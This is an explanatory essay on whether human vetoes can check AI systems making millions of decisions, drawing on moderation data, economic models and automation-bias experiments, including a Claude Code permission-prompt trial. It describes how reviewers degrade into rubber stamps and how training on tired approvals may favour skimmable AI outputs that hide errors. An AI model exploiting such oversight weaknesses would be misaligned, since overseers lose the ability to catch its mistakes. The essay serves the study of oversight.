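# Whether human veto power can meaningfully check a high-volume AI decision-maker

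## What does it mean to hold a veto over a machine that makes millions of decisions?

A veto is the power to stop or reverse a decision without the power to write a different one. Constitutions give it to presidents, monarchs and upper houses of parliament. Lawmakers and companies now rely on the same power to check automated systems, by letting a person refuse what the software decides. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, mentions benefit claims, medical diagnoses, job applications and credit among the decisions that such systems make or shape. Automated systems also make very large numbers of content moderation decisions about posts and messages on online platforms.

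An American president receives a few hundred bills in a two-year Congress and has ten days, Sundays excepted, to consider each. A machine that makes a million decisions a day makes that many in about half a minute. A reviewer with a veto over such a machine may have the same formal rights as a president and still be unable to use them. People who design, buy or live under these systems therefore have reason to ask whether the veto still restrains the machine, or whether the reviewer approves whatever arrives.

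### What a veto is, and what it is easily confused with

The classic account is Montesquieu's *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Montesquieu distinguished the power of "resolving", which is making a rule or amending someone else's, from the power of "rejecting", which is only annulling what another has resolved. The tribunes of ancient Rome had the power of rejecting. Someone who may reject may also approve, but Montesquieu thought the approval was "no more than a declaration" that the holder would not use the power. The remark fits a moderator at a screen rather well, since a moderator who clicks "approve" a thousand times adds nothing to the content of those decisions and has influence only by refusing.

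The power to correct a decision is stronger than the power to veto it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to define the difference. It models the machine as a program that can pause and ask a human a question, whose answer then enters the computation. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and halting with no output does not count as a different output. A person who can say only "proceed" or "halt" never gets a real query, because the machine has already determined the output and the person decides only whether it is produced. In the paper's example, a route planner may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the route with the driver from the start. Only the driver in the first case holds a bare veto. According to *The 2026 Singapore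 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's platform for AI agents has the same distinction, with one mode in which the user simply confirms a proposed action and another in which the user can change its parameters first.

In moderation, refusing a decision is sometimes the same as correcting it. If the only options are to remove a message or leave it, a reviewer who refuses the removal has chosen to leave it. This no longer holds when penalties come in degrees. A reviewer with only a veto who thinks a thirty-day ban should have been a warning must either let the ban stand or let the player go unpunished, and both outcomes are wrong. A veto is easier to use, though, because the reviewer only needs to recognise an error. Correcting the decision also requires being able to do the machine's task, as Chiodo and colleagues point out.

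The person hurt by a decision brings an appeal, while a reviewer can use a veto without waiting for anyone to complain. Roblox is an online world where users, many of them children, build and play games. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists 3,130,004 appeals in the EU in 2025 and 390,857 decisions fully reversed, about one in eight. Those figures leave out mistakes that nobody contested. They are also a poor guide to harmful content that was wrongly allowed, since the sender of an abusive message has no reason to appeal against its delivery.

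A shutdown stops every decision the system would have made, good and bad. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to be able to intervene in this way too, by stopping an AI agent, pausing a workflow or forcing a return to manual operation. Those powers suit a machine that has gone wrong in general, but are of little use when it is right nearly all the time and wrong in scattered cases, which is the situation a case-by-case veto is for.

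### Before, after, and in silence

A reviewer may approve a decision before it takes effect or reverse it afterwards. The EDPS regards prior approval as the more consequential kind of oversight, because the person can still prevent the harm. Decisions are often made too quickly for that. *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (Roblox, 2025) describes a text filter that blocks forbidden messages within milliseconds, before other players see them, which leaves no time for human approval. Roblox cannot block live speech in the same way, and its classifier takes up to 15 seconds, so even the automated system acts after players have heard the words. A late reversal restores more in some cases than in others. A player who gets an account back has still lost days of access, and a threatening message may be removed only after a child has read it.

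The effect of a veto also depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If the president neither signs nor returns an American bill, it becomes law after ten days, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case it dies. Designers of automated systems also have to choose whether silence counts as approval or refusal. At level six of the ten-level scale of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), the machine gives the human a limited time to veto and otherwise goes ahead. On the agent platforms that the *Singapore Consensus* surveys, the agent pauses before consequential actions and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision.

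A veto system needs a default for decisions the reviewer hasn't reached, which can either take effect or wait for approval. Either default works with ten cases a day, but both fail with a million. If unreviewed decisions take effect, they affect users just as they would if someone had looked and agreed. If they wait for approval, they pile up and the service stops, which puts pressure on the operator to hurry the reviewers or exempt whole classes of decision from review.

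Engineers describe these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop, probably borrowed from control theory, where a system measures, adjusts and measures again. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) use "in the loop" for a human who influences every decision cycle and "on the loop" for one who supervises and steps in only when necessary. If each decision is blocked until the reviewer approves it, the reviewer is in the loop, which creates the bottleneck that Methnani and colleagues warn of. If each decision goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, the reviewer is on the loop. These labels don't indicate whether the reviewer has the information or the influence to do any good, and Methnani and colleagues stress that human presence alone does not amount to control.

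### How to tell a reviewer from a rubber stamp

Four rates describe how well a veto works. The error rate, *p*, is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate, *f*, is the share of right decisions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer refuses anyway. The veto rate, *v*, is the share of all reviewed decisions that end in refusal, and it follows from the other three, provided that the reviewed cases contain errors in the usual proportion:

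*v* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A rubber stamp is a reviewer whose approval does not depend on whether the decision is right, so *h* equals *f*. Such a reviewer can still refuse some decisions, though people usually picture one who approves everything, which makes both zero. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 100, for a veto rate of 1%. A bored reviewer who refuses every hundredth case unread has the same veto rate but catches about one error, so the veto rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

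Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which decisions were wrong. One way is to mix seeded errors, which are decisions known to be wrong, in with the real ones and count how many the reviewer refuses. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests. The false refusal rate should also be measured, because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones. If 9,900 of 10,000 decisions are right, a reviewer who wrongly refuses 1% of the right ones makes 99 new mistakes, which nearly cancels out the benefit of catching all 100 wrong ones.

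Boredom of this kind probably doesn't explain most rubber-stamping. A more common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if it formally includes a human reviewer. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

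### An online world with a million decisions a day

Suppose an AI moderates a large online world and makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, each one allowing or removing a message, image or account. It is right 99% of the time, so it makes 10,000 mistakes a day. Some of these mistakes remove harmless jokes, and others let harmful content through, which also happens on real platforms. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* describes an independent audit of about two million chat messages in which university researchers found grooming attempts and threats of violence that the filter had missed.

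Reviewing a million cases a day at 30 seconds each would take people 8,333 hours. If each reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the company needs about 1,390 of them on duty every day, including weekends. If it has 20, they have 120 hours a day between them, which they can spend on many quick looks or fewer careful reviews.

| | 30 seconds a case | 5 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to review all 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 83,333 |
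| Reviewers on duty for full review | about 1,390 | about 13,900 |
| Cases that 20 reviewers can cover | 14,400 (1.44%) | 1,440 (0.144%) |
| Wrong decisions among those cases, if chance picks them | about 144 | about 14 |

A million decisions a day is a modest figure. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, companies must file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, a live public register, has shown 3,804,771,378 such statements for a 180-day period, or about 21 million a day. Of these decisions, 43% were fully automated, or about 9 million a day. A few marketplaces dominate the total. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a site that re-aggregates the data, notes that Google Shopping's removals of product listings alone run to hundreds of millions a month. But the register also leaves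 out the far more numerous decisions not to restrict content.

The numbers are larger still at Roblox, a single online world, which reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day in 2025. The company estimated that human moderation of chat alone would take "hundreds of thousands" of moderators working around the clock. With 300,000 moderators on duty at every hour of the day, each message would still get only about four seconds. If moderators spent half a minute on each message and worked six hours a day, Roblox would need roughly 8.5 million of them.

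### What a working veto needs

A veto can stop a wrong decision only if the case reaches a reviewer who can recognise the error from what they see and has time to do so. The reviewer must then dare to refuse, and the refusal must still change the outcome. The EDPS uses a similar list, taken from the researcher Sarah Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real agency, and intentions that fit the role. It separately asks organisations to allow enough time. The list seems to assume that somebody looks at the case, which is a safe assumption for a doctor with one recommendation on the screen but not for 20 people facing a million rulings.

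Whether a reviewer can recognise an error depends as much on what the display shows as on the reviewer. "Come to my house" is an ordinary invitation in a game where players build houses, but an alarming one if an adult stranger means a real address. A reviewer who sees only that line cannot tell which it is. The earlier conversation and the players' ages might settle the matter, but they take longer to read, so the five-minute review may catch errors that the half-minute look cannot. In a similar example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence.

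A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is the extreme case of too little time to use a veto. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. Chiodo and colleagues, drawing on the official investigation, report that the software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the length of a human reaction. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian unaided, but the warning came too late for anyone relying on it to use the veto.

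Courage matters because a person who overrules the machine can be blamed for it. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back for fear of the consequences if the machine later turns out to have been right. A moderator who lifts a ban is personally identified with that choice, unlike one who leaves the ban in place.

The last requirement, that refusal has an effect, can fail because the refusal comes too late, as with the message that a child has already read, or because the reviewer lacks authority. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

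These requirements multiply. The catch rate, *h*, already combines three of them (recognition, time and courage), because it measures how often reviewers refuse the wrong decisions they see. If *c* is the share of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer and *e* is the share of refusals that still change the outcome, the veto stops a share *c* × *h* × *e* of the machine's errors. If the 20 reviewers spend half a minute on each randomly chosen case, catch 70% of the errors they see, and have 90% of their refusals take effect, they stop about 91 of the day's 10,000 errors. If they caught every error they saw and every refusal took effect, they would stop 144.

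*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it. For the first requirement, this is nearly a matter of arithmetic, because with a fixed staff and no way of picking out the bad cases, *c* shrinks as volume grows. The other four requirements do not necessarily fail for the same reason. Twenty people who see one case in seventy could, in principle, judge that one carefully, refuse it without fear and have the refusal count. The question is which of these four also fail as volume grows, and whether those that still hold are enough to make the veto worth having.

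## Why would a reviewer with full power to refuse stop refusing?

Fear and laziness explain some rubber-stamping, but a diligent reviewer with a secure job can also end up approving nearly everything. When a reviewer knows little about a case and has little time to learn more, accepting the proposal of whoever has studied it is often the best choice. Economists worked out this logic in the 1990s for human managers and their subordinates in companies.

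### Whoever has the information decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior with full formal authority can still leave real authority with a better-informed subordinate. Company executives, for example, often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

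In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first. One would bring the superior a profit of *B*, and at least one is so bad that neither person would want to choose blindly. The subordinate studies the projects and has probability *e* of learning what each is worth. The superior can study them too, with probability *E* of learning the same, but this takes effort *g*(*E*), which increases ever more steeply as *E* rises. The subordinate then proposes a personal favourite, which on average gives the superior a fraction α of *B*. This fraction is higher when their interests are closer.

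A superior who has learned what the projects are worth picks the best one and can ignore the proposal. One who has learned nothing can refuse and get nothing, choose blindly and risk a disaster, or approve and get α*B* on average. Approval is the best of the three. The superior's expected payoff is therefore:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − *g*(*E*)

A superior gains by studying a case harder until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*) × *B*, where *e* is the chance that the subordinate has a proposal, α is the chance that the proposal is right for the superior, and *B* is what is at stake. If the subordinate is a machine that always has a proposal, *e* is 1 and α is its accuracy. The machine has no favourite projects, but the superior cares only how often its proposal is wrong. Learning about a case is worth 1% of what is at stake if the machine is 99% accurate and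 0.2% if it is 99.8% accurate, so a rational superior looks less closely as the machine gets more accurate.

Overload has the same effect. When a superior has many subordinates, attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others, so the superior knows less about each. Aghion and Tirole saw an advantage in this, because subordinates make less effort when they expect their bosses to overrule them. They concluded that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. That advantage doesn't apply to a text classifier, which does the same work whether or not anyone is watching.

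Reviewers have even less reason to check a decision that loses value while it waits for them. Leaving aside interest, Aghion and Tirole's formula implies that a reviewer should approve without looking if α/(1 − α) is greater than the chance per minute of settling the case multiplied by the number of minutes for which the decision matters. If the machine is 99% accurate, α/(1 − α) is 99. A reviewer with a one-in-five chance each minute of settling the case should then approve without reading any decision that matters for less than 495 minutes, or about eight hours. With a 99.8% accurate machine, the limit is nearly 42 hours. A line of game chat matters for only a few minutes, so the reviewer should never check it, but a six-month ban lasts well beyond either limit and should be checked.

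In the basic version of the model, an uninformed superior has no influence because even a poor proposal is no worse than doing nothing. But if some proposals would do real damage, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules the damage out. A moderator could likewise refuse to confirm any permanent ban until the system displays the messages that led to it. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the superior can verify at once, unlike a confidence score.

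### What a look is worth

A simpler test uses the rates from the online world. If *L* is the harm done by a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of reviewing one case, a review pays only if

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the wrong decisions they check, a wrong decision causes €50 of harm, and a 30-second check costs €0.20, based on a wage of €24 an hour. The table compares two machines that each make a million decisions a day.

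| | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions a day | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected gain from one review | €0.30 | €0.06 |
| Cost of one review | €0.20 | €0.20 |
| Gain from reviewing everything for a day | €300,000 | €60,000 |
| Cost of reviewing everything for a day | €200,000 | €200,000 |

Review costs more than it saves when the error rate falls below about 0.67%. The more accurate machine is below that rate, so reviewing its decisions loses money, even though 2,000 people a day still get a wrong decision.

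Even at an error rate of 1%, the case for review is fragile. The test leaves out false refusals, and if each of those also does €50 of harm, a reviewer who refuses one correct decision in 500 cancels the €0.10 surplus. A more careful, five-minute review would cost €2 per case and save only €0.50, even if it caught every error.

This averaging fails when a rare error causes severe harm. Suppose one of the better machine's 2,000 daily errors lets a predator arrange to meet a child, and value that harm at €1,000,000. The average harm per error rises from €50 to about €550, and the gain from a review rises from €0.06 to €0.66. Reviewing everything would then return more than three times its cost, because of one case in a million. Many people would also object to weighing such a harm against moderators' wages at all.

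Reviewers are unlikely to learn about this kind of error from experience. Someone who looks at 720 randomly chosen cases a day would see one about once in 1,390 working days, or roughly six years. Most reviewers would sincerely conclude that the machine's mistakes are trivial.

An average over all decisions also hides which ones are risky. If the severe error always occurs among 10,000 daily conversations between children and adults they don't know, checking one of those conversations is worth €60, while checking anything else is still worth about €0.06. An operator who applies the test once to all million decisions will either review far too many or miss the cases that matter most.

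### Refusing is more trouble than approving

Approving and refusing often take different amounts of effort, but the cost test treats them as equally easy. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next step in a migrant's case for an official to accept or reject. According to the campaign group Privacy International, which examined documents about the tool, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. If a written refusal takes five minutes and an approval takes half a minute, each refusal takes as long as ten approvals.

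In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint blames "design nudges" for encouraging caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office, as quoted by the ICO, says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff consider each one, and that they have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts could be accurate, because an official with no target for acceptances still clears a backlog faster by accepting.

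Unequal blame has the same effect as unequal paperwork. Suppose a wrongful refusal gets a reviewer into four times as much trouble as a wrongful approval. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble will refuse only when at least 80% sure that the machine is wrong, and so will approve a decision that looks 70% likely to be a mistake. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a similar formal model. People in the model treat the recommendation as a default and are reluctant to depart from it, perhaps because they want to avoid an audit, or because losses measured against the recommendation hurt more than equal gains please. They therefore follow the algorithm more than its information warrants. The model doesn't establish how strong this reluctance is in any real office.

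Blame can also push reviewers towards refusing too much. A moderator who approved a message that led to a child's abuse may be blamed far more than one who blocked a harmless joke. Whether reviewers approve too much or refuse too much depends on which mistakes their managers notice and punish.

### A person to take the blame

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, examines cases of quasi-automation, in which the human is only a rubber stamp. In one case, software uses booking records to pick out airline passengers for police to search. Officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because the police also use each search to test whether the software is targeting the right people. This judgment is based partly on conversations with people who know the work. The officers remain personally liable for mistakes. Wagner describes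 Facebook's outsourced moderation in similar terms. Moderators had a few seconds for each item, and another algorithm then checked their choices for consistency.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Five concern the reviewer's working conditions: too little time, training, support or information, and having to adapt to the system. Another is heavy personal liability, which suggests the reviewer is there mainly to take the blame. The last is that the reviewer very rarely disagrees with the machine, but this sign is unreliable because even a perfect reviewer rarely disagrees with an accurate machine. Time and information are better guides because an inspector can check them without knowing how many decisions were wrong.

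*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) also examines liability without control. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline, although managers had long ignored problems with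 the filters that clogged and set off the chain of events.

These operators had full power to override the automatic system, and they made things worse by using it because their instruments misled them. Anyone who supervises a machine through a poor display could reasonably take this as a warning against intervening.

The risk of becoming a scapegoat may not make reviewers more careful about approving, because refusing brings immediate and certain trouble, while blame for an approval comes only if the case turns into a scandal. A reviewer with half a minute can't tell which case that will be. Those who built or bought the system have the most reason to welcome an arrangement in which the reviewer takes the blame. Elish's cases show where blame falls after an accident, but they don't show that companies hire reviewers for this purpose, and Elish says that blame can shift to them unintentionally.

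### How approving erodes the ability to refuse

So far this section has treated the reviewer's skill as constant, but it may decline. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories, power plants and cockpits. Automation takes away the routine work through which operators learn, then leaves them the abnormal cases that require the most skill. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. The first operators to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge feared that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Similarly, a moderator who spent years removing messages personally knows slang and tricks that a successor who has only ever confirmed a machine's removals may never learn.

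Attention is a problem from the first day. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. At two cases a minute and an error rate of 0.2%, a moderator sees about one error every four hours. The comparison isn't exact, since a moderator reads and clicks rather than watching a still dial, but keeping people busy doesn't guarantee attention. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, and Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

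Bainbridge argues that the monitor has "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the human has no sound basis for rejecting the computer's answer. The argument applies well to a credit model that weighs hundreds of variables, but less well to chat moderation, where companies mostly want speed. A person with five minutes to read the whole conversation may still understand a joke better than the classifier does.

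In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend these ironies to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask their users for permission along the way. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people who hand over the demanding parts of a task become worse at judging the result.

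Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and a tired user's approval looks the same in the data as a careful user's. If training counts both as success, it may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less likely to find anything wrong. A reviewer who stops refusing would then change what later versions of the system propose, as well as letting today's errors through.

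One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already under way. This difference is real but doesn't show how much skill people lose. Much of the paper's evidence concerns people who use AI to write or program, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with it. It is plausible that a professional reviewer's judgement declines in the same way, but this is still an inference.

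### When agents multiply

Mitchell and colleagues mostly consider one person supervising one agent. When agents delegate work to other agents, the number of permission requests grows much faster than the number of tasks. If an agent divides a job among five others and each asks permission for ten actions, the job produces 50 requests. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each can get through little more than two such jobs an hour.

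When agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow, scrutiny gives way to overtrust, fatigue and loss of skill. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation". They infer it from earlier research on human reviewers and do not measure it in multi-agent systems. They warn that saturation can set in long before any visible failure, because approvals keep arriving on time.

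Their main remedy is to set a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the operator must slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. This is the opposite of what usually happens when a queue builds up, and it sacrifices some of the speed the company bought the agents for. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, so that reviewers stay in practice.

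### When checking less is a mistake

These arguments all imply that people will check machines less as the machines improve, and sometimes they should. If a machine gets 1% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, reviewing every decision in the online world still leaves 4,000 errors a day. A machine with an error rate of 0.2% and no reviewers makes 2,000. The second arrangement is better for users and saves the company €200,000 a day.

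The same reasoning goes wrong when whoever decides whether to review doesn't suffer the harm. A company pays for its moderators, but the banned player or the threatened child suffers most of the harm from a mistake. If a mistake does €50 of harm but costs the company only €5 in lost custom and complaints, review costs the company more than it saves at any error rate below about 6.7%. That is ten times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted. Between those two thresholds, a company that follows its own interest will drop reviews that are worth having.

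A low average error rate can also hide a group for which the machine makes far more errors. Suppose that 20,000 of the million daily messages are in a minority language and the machine gets 5% of them wrong. Then 2% of the messages account for 1,000 errors, half of the day's total. Reviewing one of these messages is worth €1.50, far more than it costs, even though the overall error rate of 0.2% makes review look unnecessary.

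The most serious difficulty is that the test depends on knowing *p*, and many operators would estimate it from how often their reviewers refuse. Suppose reviewers look at everything, never refuse a right decision, and refuse 1,200 cases a day. That count is consistent with a machine error rate of 0.2% and reviewers who catch 60% of the mistakes, which lets 800 errors through. It is also consistent with an error rate of 1% and exhausted reviewers who catch 12%, which lets 8,800 through. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest treating a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign of growing acquiescence. An operator who takes it as proof that the machine has improved will cut the review budget when the reviewers most need more time.

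## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes in experiments?

Experimenters plant the errors themselves, so they know which decisions a reviewer should refuse and can tell whether a reviewer refuses few decisions because the machine is accurate or because the reviewer is tired. Their results also test the assumption in the cost example above that reviewers catch 60% of errors. At the example's error rate of 1%, review saves more than it costs only if reviewers catch more than 40% of the errors in the decisions they review.

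Research on automation bias began in aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996, and Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does automation bias decision-making?* in 1999. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) linked it to complacency, the habit of no longer monitoring a machine that has been reliable, and treated both as problems of attention.

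*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence that is easily available, as when a moderator confirms a ban without opening the conversation. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as when a moderator reads the conversation, sees that the threat was a joke and still confirms the ban. Giving moderators more time per case wouldn't help with the strong form.

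Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their research wasn't about machines, but an accurate machine's mistakes are also rare, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them as the machine improves, even if the reviewers are as skilled and willing as before.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a job

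Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running commands, so the user can veto each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of that veto with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

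The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
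| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Six additional commands are too few to measure that gap precisely, but they suggest that people are unlikely to catch what a good classifier misses.

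Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless. If the testers in long sessions refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, they were barely more likely to refuse the dangerous command than a harmless one, and their review was close to a rubber stamp.

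Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the classifier and published the trial to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

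The tasks were also artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Under real stakes, the 13.6% would have to triple to reach the 40% at which review is worthwhile in the online world.

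### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

Permission prompts interrupted the testers' coding, whereas *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose only task was to judge cases. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI.

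The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had chosen its answers, which were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, giving participants another sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so participants caught 58% of the AI's mistakes. That is not much better than the 50% or so they would have caught by ignoring the AI and guessing at random.

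Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, a popular remedy for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Schlicker and colleagues therefore expected the group that decided first to catch more errors. In the last block, that group's final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this reversal may not recur, but the trial doesn't support the remedy.

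The same group's first answers were about as accurate at the end of the trial as at the beginning, so participants could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart. But their confidence in those answers fell, and they gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves more than the machine. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, which persists even when people must answer before seeing the AI's answer.

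After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Counting how often participants' first answers differed from the AI's could have revealed the failure. Those first answers stayed steady while the AI went from 90% right to 0%, so disagreements must have been far more common by the end. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice such shifts. Having people decide first could therefore provide useful data even if it doesn't help them decide, but it requires someone to judge every case from scratch.

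The participants also lowered accuracy while the AI was working. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants using it scored 81%. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught.

Schlicker and colleagues tested one small task in a quiet room, without a patient or other clinical information, and compressed the machine's decline into 40 cases. In practice, a fault might be harder to notice, and doctors would be busier. The researchers also can't say how much the mismatched pictures contributed to the poor result in the last block. But the mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it did not noticeably lower the accuracy of the first answers.

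### Wrong suggestions, false alarms and silence

Radiologists have more experience checking a machine's work than most professionals, because software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for decades. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

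In a similar experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested grades that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

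| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the lowest possible catch rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggested grade and then choose another wrong one. It may also exaggerate the harm done by the AI, because some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without the AI.

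Experience made more difference in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

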